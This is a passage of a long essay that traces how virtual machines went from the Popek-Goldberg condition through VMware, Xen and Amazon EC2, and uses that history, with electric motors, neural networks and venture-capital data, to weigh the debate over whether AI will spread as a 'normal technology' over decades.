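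1. The hypervisor runs in privileged mode, and everything in the guest runs in user mode, including the guest's operating system.
2. Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the processor at full speed.
3. When the guest's operating system tries a privileged instruction, the processor traps to the hypervisor.
4. The hypervisor works out what the instruction would have done on a real computer, makes that change in its own record of the virtual machine, and lets the guest continue.

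This works only if the processor traps whenever the hypervisor needs to step in. Popek and Goldberg called an instruction sensitive if it changes the machine's protected state, such as the current mode or the area of memory in use, or if its result depends on that state. Their condition is that all sensitive instructions must be privileged:

{instructions that change protected state} ∪ {instructions whose results depend on it} ⊆ {privileged instructions}

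Every instruction that reads or changes protected state must hand control to the hypervisor when a guest uses it. Popek and Goldberg proved that a processor with this property can run virtual machines that behave like the real computer, apart from timing and the amount of memory, and run only slightly slower. The hypervisor also keeps control of the hardware.

The x86 processors in most personal computers failed the condition because of instructions such as popf, which loads a set of flags into the processor. One of these flags determines whether devices such as disks and keyboards may interrupt the current work. An operating system turns interrupts off while it changes data that nothing else should touch until the change is complete. It can do this with popf in privileged mode, but in user mode the processor leaves the interrupt flag unchanged and does not trap.

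Inside a virtual machine, the guest's operating system runs in user mode. If it uses popf to turn interrupts off, they stay on and the hypervisor gets no signal. The hypervisor may then deliver an interrupt when the guest needs to avoid one. In 2000, John Robin and Cynthia Irvine counted 17 x86 instructions with problems of this general kind.

### Why interest faded

*Hardware and Software Support for Virtualization*, by Bugnion, Nieh and Tsafrir, says that chip designers ignored the condition for decades, although it was simple and had been published. They had little commercial reason to follow it. In the 1970s DEC, Honeywell, HP, Intel and Xerox brought out smaller, cheaper machines that lacked the hardware for virtual memory or for trapping every sensitive instruction. Cheap personal computers then weakened the case for sharing, since users with their own computers did not need to share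 someone else's.

Operating systems also improved. By the early 1980s they could keep programs apart well enough for most purposes, and designers dropped virtual machines in favour of systems built around a single operating system. IBM's mainframe customers kept using virtual machines, but researchers mostly moved to other subjects. Herbert notes that virtual machine hypervisors hardly came up at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, a leading conference in the field, for nearly twenty years after about 1975.

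The x86 design became dominant partly by accident. Intel had planned for its next main processor to be the iAPX 432, which had elaborate hardware for protecting memory. The 432 shipped in 1981, late and over budget, and ran up to 95 times slower than rival processors on some tests. Meanwhile, Intel had started the 8086, the first x86 chip, as a rushed project to protect its market share. This stopgap became the main product line, and Randal suggests that the 432's failure left Intel more interested in speed than in memory protection.

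Intel could meet the Popek–Goldberg condition when customers gave it a reason. Starting with the 80386 in 1985, x86 processors had a mode that ran virtual copies of the older 8086 and fully satisfied the condition. Windows 95 used it to run old MS-DOS programs. The mode could not run a modern 32-bit operating system, but it suggests that Intel hadn't added broader support mainly because it had other priorities.

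### Disco and VMware

Researchers returned to virtual machines to solve a different problem. At Stanford in the 1990s, John Hennessy's group was building a computer with too many processors for existing operating systems to run on, and Mendel Rosenblum was working on new ones that could. In *Reinventing Virtual Machines*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Rosenblum recalls that the computer maker Sequent liked the idea, but its team was too small for such a large change and its machines also had to run Windows. On the flight home, he thought of using virtual machines to divide a big computer into parts that existing operating systems could manage.

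Rosenblum and his students described the resulting system, Disco, in 1997. They named it after the music of the 1970s because other researchers regarded virtual machines as a bad idea from the same decade. Disco's MIPS processors also failed the Popek–Goldberg condition, so the team had to make small changes to the guest operating system and recompile all of it. They changed some build settings, 15 low-level statements and two files describing the layout of memory.

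That solution would not work for Windows, whose source code belonged to Microsoft. Rosenblum and four others founded VMware in 1998 to run unmodified operating systems on ordinary PCs. Bugnion, Devine and colleagues (2012) recall in *Bringing Virtualization to the x86 Architecture with the Original VMware Workstation* that different companies made the processors, computers and operating systems, and that none of them was asking for virtual machines. VMware therefore needed a method that worked without their help.

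VMware used binary translation, which rewrites a guest's instructions while the guest is running. Ordinary programs are already written to run in user mode, so VMware ran them directly on the processor and translated only the kernel, the core of the guest's operating system. The hypervisor read a short block of kernel code, at most 12 instructions, and copied the harmless ones almost unchanged. It replaced each sensitive instruction with code that acted on the virtual machine's own record. For example, where the kernel would have switched off the processor's interrupts, the new code changed one bit in the record, and the hypervisor held back interrupts for that guest.

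The hypervisor stores each translated block and reuses it whenever the guest runs the same code again, so there is less to translate the longer the guest runs. It also links blocks that usually follow one another, which lets the guest move between them without calling the translator.

Starting a computer is a hard test of this method, because much of the code runs only once. *The Evolution of an x86 Virtual Machine Monitor*, by Agesen, Garthwaite and colleagues, reports that VMware translated about 962,000 blocks of code while starting Windows XP and immediately shutting it down. Each block took roughly three microseconds, so translation took about three seconds of a run that lasted about a minute. Translation itself therefore added little time, though this figure excludes a virtual machine's other overheads, such as managing the guest's memory.

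VMware's first prototype took eight hours to start Windows. Rosenblum considered this good news, because the team now knew everything that Windows required of the hardware and only had to make the prototype faster. VMware released its first product in 1999, about a year after the company began. *Splitting Machines* (Smith, 2026) recounts that the team also spent a long time on IBM's OS/2 but gave up because it used the processor in ways that no other guest operating system did.

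VMware's achievement was compatible with the theory of virtualisation, though people often describe it as something the theory had ruled out. Adams and Agesen point out in *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization* (2006) that Popek and Goldberg's 1974 paper never excluded methods other than trap and emulate. The 1974 paper even described a hybrid hypervisor that runs ordinary programs directly and handles the guest's operating system entirely in software. VMware's design follows that outline but uses fast translation instead of slow step-by-step interpretation. The x86 also came close to meeting the weaker condition for a hybrid. Only four instructions violated it, and in practice they did little more than let a program detect that it was running in a virtual machine.

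Even so, experts had stopped looking for a practical way to virtualise Intel's processors. Intel's own engineers believed there wasn't one. Robin and Irvine also concluded that no practical and secure method was possible, in a paper published in 2000, when VMware's product was already on sale.

### Xen and support from the processor makers

A team at the University of Cambridge took a different approach in 2003 with Xen, a free hypervisor. They changed the source code of the guest's kernel so that it called the hypervisor directly for any operation that needed privileged mode, instead of translating the kernel. This technique, called paravirtualisation, was fast and required no changes to the guest's applications, but it suited open-source systems such as Linux much better than Windows. Randal traces it back to VM/370, though the name was new.

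By then virtual machines had enough customers to interest the chip makers. Intel added hardware support in 2005, and AMD soon offered a similar design. The new processors had an extra mode for guests, with its own copy of the protected state. In that mode popf changed the guest's own interrupt flag, as the guest's kernel required, without the hypervisor having to intervene. Intel's designers used the Popek–Goldberg theorem as their framework, three decades after its publication.

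Adams and Agesen, who both worked for VMware, compared the new hardware with their company's translation method on an Intel processor. The hardware was slower in many of the demanding tests:

| Operation | No virtual machine | Binary translation | First hardware support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 265 seconds | 393 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Creating and ending 40,000 processes | 6.0 seconds | 36.9 seconds | 106.4 seconds |
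| One request from a program to the operating system | 242 cycles | 2,308 cycles | 246 cycles |
| One change to the guest's memory tables | 1 cycle | 391 cycles | 12,733 cycles |

The last two rows explain most of the pattern. With hardware support, a program's requests went straight to the guest's operating system, so the hardware did better on a Windows web server and on a graphics test that made many such requests. Its weak point was memory. An operating system keeps tables that translate each program's memory addresses into physical locations, and a virtual machine must also translate the guest's locations into the real ones. The first chips left the hypervisor to combine the two translations in software, so every time the guest changed its tables, the processor had to switch to the hypervisor and back, which took thousands of cycles.

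The comparison had limits. Adams and Agesen compared a new, experimental hypervisor with a mature commercial product, and they acknowledged that translation could not fully protect the hypervisor from 64-bit guests on the Intel chip they used. Intel wanted the first version to make hypervisors simpler and let them run any operating system unmodified, and it had not promised higher speed.

Later chips removed most of the disadvantage. In 2007 and 2008 AMD and Intel added hardware that handled both memory translations. A switch to the hypervisor and back took 3,963 cycles on an Intel design of 2005 and 784 on one from 2011, according to Bugnion, Nieh and Tsafrir. IBM had already dealt with the frequent switches and the memory tables in hardware for its System/370 mainframes, and the new chips used similar ideas.

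AMD had also nearly closed off the software route by accident. When it extended the x86 to 64 bits in 2003, it removed a memory-protection feature that looked obsolete but that VMware's translator relied on to keep guests away from the hypervisor. After customers asked for the feature back, AMD restored it in a later revision because it saw value in virtual machines. Intel never offered it for 64-bit software, so VMware needed Intel's hardware support to run 64-bit guests on those chips.

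### Amazon's rented computers

By the early 2000s, companies had a strong reason to buy virtual machines. Their servers had become so powerful that most were partly idle, as Agesen and colleagues note. A hypervisor let a company move the work of several servers onto one. IBM's early users had shared a small computer among many people, whereas these companies wanted to divide a large computer that a single task could not fill.

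Amazon applied the same idea to customers outside the company. In 2006 it opened a storage service, S3, and a trial version of the Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rented out virtual machines by the hour. EC2 ran on Xen, free software that worked on ordinary processors, so a rental service did not have to wait for the new hardware. Rosenblum says the large cloud companies chose free software over VMware's expensive product, which is one reason the firm that revived virtual machines did not become the standard supplier for the cloud.

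From the late 1960s, firms such as National CSS rented out time on computers running CP-67, which customers reached by telephone line. The machines Amazon rented out were more useful because by 2006 the internet connected them to the public. A business could run its website on one, and a start-up did not have to buy servers.

To offer this, Amazon had to combine the hypervisor with several other things:

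- **Networks:** Customers needed fast connections to control their machines from a distance, and so did the people who used their websites. The machines inside a data centre also had to exchange data quickly without exposing one customer's traffic to another.
- **Data centres:** A customer can rent a machine at short notice only if the supplier has spare ones running. With a large stock, the supplier can spread peaks in demand over many customers and move work away from broken hardware.
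- **Billing:** The supplier has to measure what each customer uses. Xen's designers had built in precise accounting for this purpose, and Randal says that it led directly to EC2.
- **Operating practice:** Software, not a technician, had to take an order, find room on a suitable computer, start the virtual machine and clear it away afterwards. Otherwise the labour would have cost more than an hour's rent.

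Randal writes from Cambridge, where Xen began, and may give Xen somewhat too much credit. But the accounting was an unusual feature at the time, and the dates fit, since Amazon was already working on EC2 in 2005, two years after the Xen team published its design.

These additions are complements in the sense used earlier, and most of them had little to do with virtual machines themselves. A perfect x86 hypervisor in 1990 could have helped a company test software or run two operating systems, but not produced EC2, because few people had an internet connection and there was no large market for websites. Once the complements were in place, virtual machines spread quickly. The research firm IDC estimated that by 2009 companies were running more virtual machines than physical servers.

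### Containers

A virtual machine includes a complete operating system, which takes up memory and time. Containers also keep programs apart but use less of both, because all the containers on a computer share one kernel. The kernel shows each container only its own files, programs and portion of the resources. Docker, released in 2013, made containers popular by packaging a program with everything it needs to run.

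Containers also have a long history. Many accounts begin with chroot, a command that Bell Labs added to Unix in 1979 to confine a program to one part of the file system. Bill Joy moved it to Berkeley's version of Unix in 1982 so he could build different versions of the system in separate directories. Randal goes back further, to the "capability" systems of the 1960s, which gave each program an explicit list of the memory it could use. Several of those projects ran out of money or proved too complicated, and the failure of Intel's 432 made the approach look unpromising. Herbert sees containers as a return, in many ways, to IBM's M44/44X, which isolated programs without copying the whole computer.

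The safety advantage of virtual machines and the speed advantage of containers are both less reliable than engineers commonly suggest. Containers share a kernel, which gives an attacker another route from one to the next, but in 2018 researchers found processor flaws, including Spectre and Meltdown, that could defeat the isolation of both containers and virtual machines. One group made a few changes to Xen and started virtual machines 50 to 200 times faster than Docker started containers.

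### Where the forty years went

The 42 years between Nelson's plan and EC2 divide as follows. The boundaries are approximate, and most periods involved more than one cause.

| Period | Years | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1972 | 8 | Hard problems in sharing memory and copying a whole computer |
| 1972–about 1980 | 8 | Smaller machines without the necessary hardware |
| About 1980–1997 | 17 | Little demand outside mainframes |
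| 1997–2003 | 6 | Finding ways around processors that failed the condition |
| 2003–2006 | 3 | Turning hypervisors into a rental service |

On this division, researchers and engineers spent about 14 years on hard technical problems, in two separate periods. Even the second period may have been less difficult than this suggests, because VMware had a product about a year after it was founded, and Xen was a university project. But both drew on earlier work. VMware's translator used techniques developed for simulating one computer on another, and it needed a processor fast enough to make the extra work tolerable. A team attempting the same thing in 1985 would have had neither the techniques nor a fast enough processor.

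The 17 quiet years seem mainly due to a lack of demand. PC makers did not ask for virtual machines, and Intel built a special mode for MS-DOS when it saw a use for one. Demand may have been low because the product did not exist. If the 80386 had fully met the Popek–Goldberg condition, a small company might have written a hypervisor for it years before VMware, and customers might have discovered uses that nobody had requested. People would then have used virtual machines to test software and run old programs sooner, but the cloud would probably not have arrived much earlier, since idle servers and a public internet both date from the 1990s.

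Relearning the old ideas took less time than it might appear. Chip designers had forgotten Popek and Goldberg's condition for virtualisation, researchers dismissed the subject as a relic, and Intel and AMD had to rediscover the value of memory hardware that IBM already had. But Popek and Goldberg's paper was still easy to find in libraries, and IBM never stopped supporting virtual machines on its mainframes, so Rosenblum's group could find the old ideas when it wanted them. The clearest delay was the two or three years between the first hardware support and the versions that fixed its memory problem, and that did not delay EC2. Forgetting may have done more harm earlier, by allowing the x86 to develop in a way that led experts to think it couldn't be virtualised.

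More researchers would therefore have helped much less in the years when little was happening in virtualisation than they might have with the immune reaction to mRNA. A better hypervisor in 1985 would have had few users. By 1997, when Disco was published, most of what virtualisation needed to be widely useful was in place or on the way, and EC2 launched nine years later.

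## Waiting for infrastructure and reorganised work

Virtual machines were of little use to the general public until complements such as networks, data centres and online customers existed. Enabling infrastructure is a complement that many later projects share. For example, start-ups have rented Amazon's computers since 2006.

An invention can work and still go unused for years because something it depends on is missing, and more of the other things it needs can't make up for that. A video service can't attract viewers without fast internet connections, however good its software is. Often nobody has a reason to supply the missing piece. Companies don't want to lay cables for services that don't exist yet, entrepreneurs don't start services without cables, and a firm that pays for shared infrastructure can rarely charge everyone who benefits. The missing piece therefore often comes from people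 who built it for some other purpose.

The history of steam shows the difference between a missing complement and an unfinished invention. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, and ships and locomotives took about a hundred, according to Roots of Progress (2024). Much of the delay was due to the engine itself, which burned too much coal, weighed too much and at first could not turn a wheel smoothly. Complements mattered more later. Railways carried goods only as far as the station, so they needed horses for the rest of the journey. An agricultural census of 1860 reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses", so a decline in horses would have been a poor measure of steam's progress.

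### Cloud computing and the cost of a first test

In the 1990s, a company that wanted to do business online had to buy servers, networking equipment and storage before it knew whether it would have any customers. From 2006 it could rent them from Amazon instead. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) used the launch of Amazon's cloud service to measure what happens to new companies when infrastructure that many of them need suddenly becomes cheap.

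They studied 8,961 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010. They separated industries in which a typical firm could run its business on rented computers, such as software, media and retail, from industries in which it could not, such as drugs, medical devices and semiconductors. They then compared 2002–05 with 2006–10 in both groups:

effect = (change in cloud industries) − (change in other industries)

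The subtraction removes anything that affected all start-ups equally, such as a general shortage of money. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and Ewens and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before 2006.

First funding rounds in the cloud industries became about 20% smaller relative to those in other industries. But start-ups that survived for three years had raised as much in total as before. Renting a computer costs more per unit than owning one, so the cloud mainly helped companies by letting them put off large purchases until they knew whether they had customers. Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015 and then moved them to its own.

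Postponing a cost can decide whether a venture is worth trying at all. Suppose a venture has a 1% chance of being worth 200 and otherwise ends up worth nothing. If the investor must spend 5 at the start, the average result is a loss:

0.01 × 200 − 5 = −3

Now suppose a test costing 0.5 shows for certain whether the venture will succeed, and the investor spends the 5 only if it passes:

0.01 × (200 − 5) − 0.5 = 1.45

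An investor who backs a hundred such ventures spends 50 on tests and 5 on the one that passes, and ends up with 200. Without the test, the same hundred ventures would cost 500. The test makes the successful venture slightly more expensive, but each of the 99 failures costs a tenth as much.

The general rule in the paper is that an investor should pay for a test if the chance of passing it is greater than

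*X* / (*p* × *V* − *Y*)

where *X* is the cost of the test, *Y* the cost of continuing, *V* the value of success and *p* the chance of success for a venture that has passed. A cheaper test lowers the threshold and brings in riskier ventures. The test must also be informative. In the example above, the whole gain disappears if about 29% of the ventures that are going to fail also pass the test, because the investor then spends 5 on too many of them. A short trial of a website can reveal a lot about demand, while an early trial of a cancer drug costs far more and leaves much more doubt.

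Investors behaved much as the rule predicts. Dividing Ewens and colleagues' counts of newly funded firms by the number of years in each period gives these annual averages:

| Industry | 2002–05 | 2006–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud industries | 385 | 721 |
| All other industries | 352 | 472 |
| Biopharmaceuticals (included in "other") | 87 | 113 |
| Semiconductors (included in "other") | 44 | 19 |
| Renewable energy (included in "other") | 9 | 43 |

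The number of initial investments in cloud industries nearly doubled. The founders were younger, and fewer of them had started a company before. Their companies failed more often, but those that raised a second round of funding had risen 15 to 20% more in value by then, relative to start-ups in other industries. Ewens and colleagues take this as evidence that investors were backing more long shots, since companies that were merely worse would not have gained so much when they succeeded. Investors also supervised the new companies less and were less likely to take a seat on the board.

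The share of newly funded firms in industries with expensive early tests fell from about 48% to about 40%, but the number of such firms rose by about a third, and Ewens and colleagues found no evidence that cloud start-ups had drawn investors' money away from them. Among these industries, semiconductor start-ups fell by more than half while renewable energy start-ups rose almost fivefold from a very low base, so something other than the price of a first test must have driven at least some of the change.

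Other things were also making software cheaper to develop in these years, above all free programming tools. Ewens and colleagues accept that these may have contributed. But the effect mostly disappeared when they moved the supposed start date a year earlier or later, and their results held when they left out smartphone-related companies and data from 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a shared complement can quickly increase the number of ideas people try, but weaker evidence about how soon those ideas changed the economy.

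### Neural networks, graphics chips and labelled photographs

The complements to neural networks took much longer to arrive. McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron in 1943, 69 years before deep networks became the main way to label images. For much of that time, researchers also lacked a well-known way to train a network with several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were using it to read handwritten postcodes. The wait for complements is therefore better measured from 1986 to 2012, about 26 years.

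Researchers lacked computing power and labelled examples. Training a network means repeating simple arithmetic over millions of connections for every example, many times over, and ordinary processors did this too slowly. Graphics processors, developed for video games, do many such calculations at once. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, software that made these processors much easier to use for other work. To supply labelled examples, a team led by Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs from the web, which it presented in 2009. The team had paid people to label the photographs through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that Amazon had opened in 2005.

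In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million of these photographs in five or six days, using two graphics cards made for gamers. In that year's ImageNet competition, the network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Newer techniques contributed to the network's success, but an experiment from 2010 suggests that chips and photographs account for much of it. Dan Cireşan and colleagues used a graphics card to train a plain network with ordinary backpropagation, a method more than twenty years old, and added many artificially distorted examples to the training data. Their network set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits.

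Narayanan and Kapoor offer another explanation for the delay, which is herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd into popular ideas. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they blame it for "the sidelining of research on neural networks for many decades". The two explanations fit together. Weak computers produced weak results, which drove researchers away, and with so few left in the field, nobody had much reason to label a million photographs. More interest in neural networks around 2000 might have produced a large dataset several years earlier. It would have done less to speed up chip development, because gamers were paying for most of it and a small group of researchers could not have replaced that market.

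### Electric motors and rebuilt factories

Some complements cannot be bought. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared computers with the electric motor to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, usually near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners who bought an electric motor often put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shaft and belts, so the factory worked much as before. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, stop one machine without stopping the others, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

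In 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. David's main explanation is that factory owners had little reason to tear down sound buildings full of shafts, particularly while electricity was expensive. Architects and engineers also needed time to learn how to design the new kind of plant. Expanding industries that were putting up new buildings anyway, such as electrical machinery and transport equipment, switched sooner.

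The benefit appeared in the statistics in the 1920s, when productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points. David compared industries and attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors. This is a correlation, and industries that rebuilt their factories may also have improved in other ways. But the motor itself is unlikely to have caused the delay, since engineers already understood what it could do at the turn of the century.

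### Adoption lags across countries

One famous case can't show how long adoption usually takes. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled data on 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

This adoption lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so 45 years is not the time until most people use it. Comin and Hobijn rarely had a record of the first use, so they inferred the lag from the shape of the later growth curve. The average also includes many poor countries, which usually adopted a technology later than the country where it began. Like the studies of approved drugs, the sample leaves out technologies that never spread. A forecaster should not simply add 45 years to a technology's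 invention date to predict when it will change work in the United States.

The trend in adoption times may be more useful than the average. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but falling further behind in how intensively people used it. A technology can evidently be present in a country for decades before people use it intensively, and much of the argument about AI depends on the same distinction between arrival and intensive use.

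### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay behind Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy on a scale comparable with electricity, but over decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as other powerful general-purpose technologies have.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the argument more simply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, so a more capable model changes little until it has passed through the later stages of innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish how individual users learn from how firms reorganise and laws change, because the last two often require people to act together, and how long that takes is harder to predict. American air traffic controllers,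 for instance, still rely on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

They argue that better models do not remove these obstacles, because the obstacles lie outside the models. They add that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so other things, such as regulation, now often limit the output of an office or a laboratory. The gains may also cancel out in some fields, such as litigation, where neither side is better off if both can write twice as many documents.

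Another reason for slow progress, on this argument, is that some technologies have to be tested in real use. *Lab vs. Life*, an explanation of the essay, contrasts Waymo's twenty years of development with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. AlphaZero could learn what worked entirely on a computer, whereas Waymo had to test each stage on real roads.

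Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, has become more conditional. In the 2025 guide, they say the framework holds even if AI improves itself, although they accept in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thinks that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but expects future jobs to be radically different.

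### What the critics dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They examined about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cited a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, first objects that these examples describe the most cautious institutions, and argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

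According to AI Futures Project, people can also use chatbots without waiting for an institution to approve them. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors quietly ask ChatGPT about their patients. AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The questions differed, but the gap is so wide that neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

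The most important point in AI Futures Project's reply is that AI companies would adopt first, because they face little regulation and are already expert users. In its scenario, these companies use their own models to speed up research, and the resulting systems then help everyone else overcome bureaucratic obstacles. If this is right, slow adoption in hospitals and factories would delay the benefits there without delaying the technology's development. But the argument assumes that AI research has no slow steps of its own, and a superhuman system would still have to persuade a regulator or wait for a building to be finished.

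Narayanan and Kapoor compared generative AI, which 40% of Americans had adopted within two years, with the personal computer, which 20% had adopted within three. They doubted that AI was spreading faster, because a computer was expensive and its owners may have used it for more hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and those took years to spread. It also argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That is a fair point about how strange AI may turn out to be, but it concedes much of the case for slow economic change. The paper accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

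*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the only basic disagreement left is whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a person can do. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could supply some of its own complements by planning a firm's reorganisation, training its staff and doing much of the new work itself. Skills and management would then stop being scarce, but ownership, legal permission and customers' trust would be harder to obtain because other people have to grant them. A new company that started with AI would have less to reorganise, and David's evidence on factories suggests that starting afresh can be quicker than converting an existing firm.

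### AI adoption by access, hours and output

People disagree about current adoption partly because they mix three measures: how many people have used AI, how much they use it, and how much it affects output.

By the first measure, AI has spread very quickly. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), counted about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that ChatGPT's early growth figures mostly reflected curiosity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but that number had apparently only doubled a year later. The 2025 figure shows that growth continued well beyond those early users. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a feature can be available to hundreds of millions of people who hardly use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models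 that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Usage rose sharply once GPT-5, released in August 2025, began choosing the model automatically. This product change removed much of the barrier to use almost at once, which suggests that not every habit takes years to change.

Access to generative AI has spread much further than heavy use. Chatterji and colleagues counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week, or fewer than four per user per day, and more than 70% were unrelated to work. In the United States, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2025, up from about 45% a year earlier. But people used it in only 5.7% of working hours, up from 4.1% the previous November.

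If the share of hours followed an S-shaped curve at that pace, it would reach half in about six years, whereas factory motors took about twenty years to go from 5% of power to half. The calculation can't support a forecast, because it rests on two surveys nine months apart and there may be many hours in which AI is of no use. But it does show that use can be low and still grow rapidly. AI Futures Project also points out that time spent is an imperfect guide to importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Hours of human use also leave out the work of software agents that run unattended.

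Evidence of an effect on output was even weaker in 2025. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable change in earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects of more than one or two percent. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were far less capable, and pay can stay the same while output rises. Still, small time savings are what one would expect if firms had adopted chatbots without reorganising work around them, as factories once installed electric motors but kept the old shafts.

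In accounts from 2026, AI's effects vary widely between occupations. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that the programming tool Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. Lambert (2026), who works in AI, spent several weeks that summer away from the industry and concluded in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert thinks the change could take a century. Lee Vinsel told historians in a November talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), that people were taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable. Lambert and Vinsel offer impressions rather than measurements of output. But AI can transform programming while changing little at home, and each side in the debate tends to cite only the evidence that supports its view.

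The figures support the critics on access and, so far, Narayanan and Kapoor on output, but they don't show how long the second stage will take. Factory owners had hardly begun to use electric motors in 1899, and no one could have told from that year's low figure whether the rest of the transition would take ten years or forty.

### Faster spread on existing infrastructure

A technology that needs new infrastructure may spread slowly, but later technologies can use that infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe how, to get online in the 1990s, a household had to buy an expensive computer, pay for a slow telephone connection and wait for useful websites to appear. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached people through phones and browsers they already had, and ran in the kind of data centres that cloud companies had spent years learning to operate.

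Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". That looks too cautious for the first stage. Comin and Hobijn's finding that newer technologies arrive sooner also suggests that diffusion has sped up, as does Roots of Progress's observation that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. An average lag that mixes railways with the internet will therefore probably overstate how long a purely digital product takes to reach its users. Even so, Roots of Progress expects the transition to AI to take decades.

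Existing infrastructure helps only with the stages it serves. Cloud computing made it cheaper to test a website but did almost nothing for drug companies. Programming has changed quickly partly because programmers already kept their work in digital form, had automatic tests to catch mistakes and could install a new tool in minutes. Similarly, researchers predicting protein shapes could use a public archive that biologists had spent decades filling. A hospital with records in several incompatible systems lacks these advantages, and a better model will not supply the missing data.

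AI also needs some complements on a larger scale than earlier digital products did. Narayanan recommends that governments invest in energy infrastructure, open data, workforce training and public understanding of AI. Data and training materials are cheap to copy once they exist, but each additional power station is expensive to build and can support only as much computing as its output allows.

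## Whether breakthroughs are sums of small steps

Even with every complement in place, a technology still has to become good enough to use. Newcomen's steam engine needed decades of changes, and VMware's first prototype took eight hours to start Windows. Histories like these suggest that a breakthrough is a long sequence of small improvements that people have to make one after another and cannot rush.

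The argument for slow progress combines three claims: most gains come from small improvements that build on earlier work, these improvements have to come in order, and people have to make them. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a technology might improve through a thousand small changes that a thousand teams could make at the same time, or through a few that work only in sequence. The argument also depends less on the size of the steps than it seems to, because small steps add up quickly if each one is fast.

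### Small improvements in factories and refineries

The economist Samuel Hollander used DuPont's cost records to work out why rayon had become cheaper to make at the company's plants (*The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, 1965). He separated major technical changes from minor ones, counting a change as minor if skilled engineers would have expected it to be fairly easy to develop. In most of the plants, minor changes accounted for about two-thirds or more of the savings from new techniques.

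John Enos found a similar pattern in oil refining, where new processes for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol arrived from 1913 onwards. In *A Measure of the Rate of Technological Progress in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1958), Enos compared the savings from introducing new processes with the savings from later improving them. Introducing new processes cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, and improving them cut costs by 4.5%. Over ten years, those rates would lower costs by about 14% and 37%.

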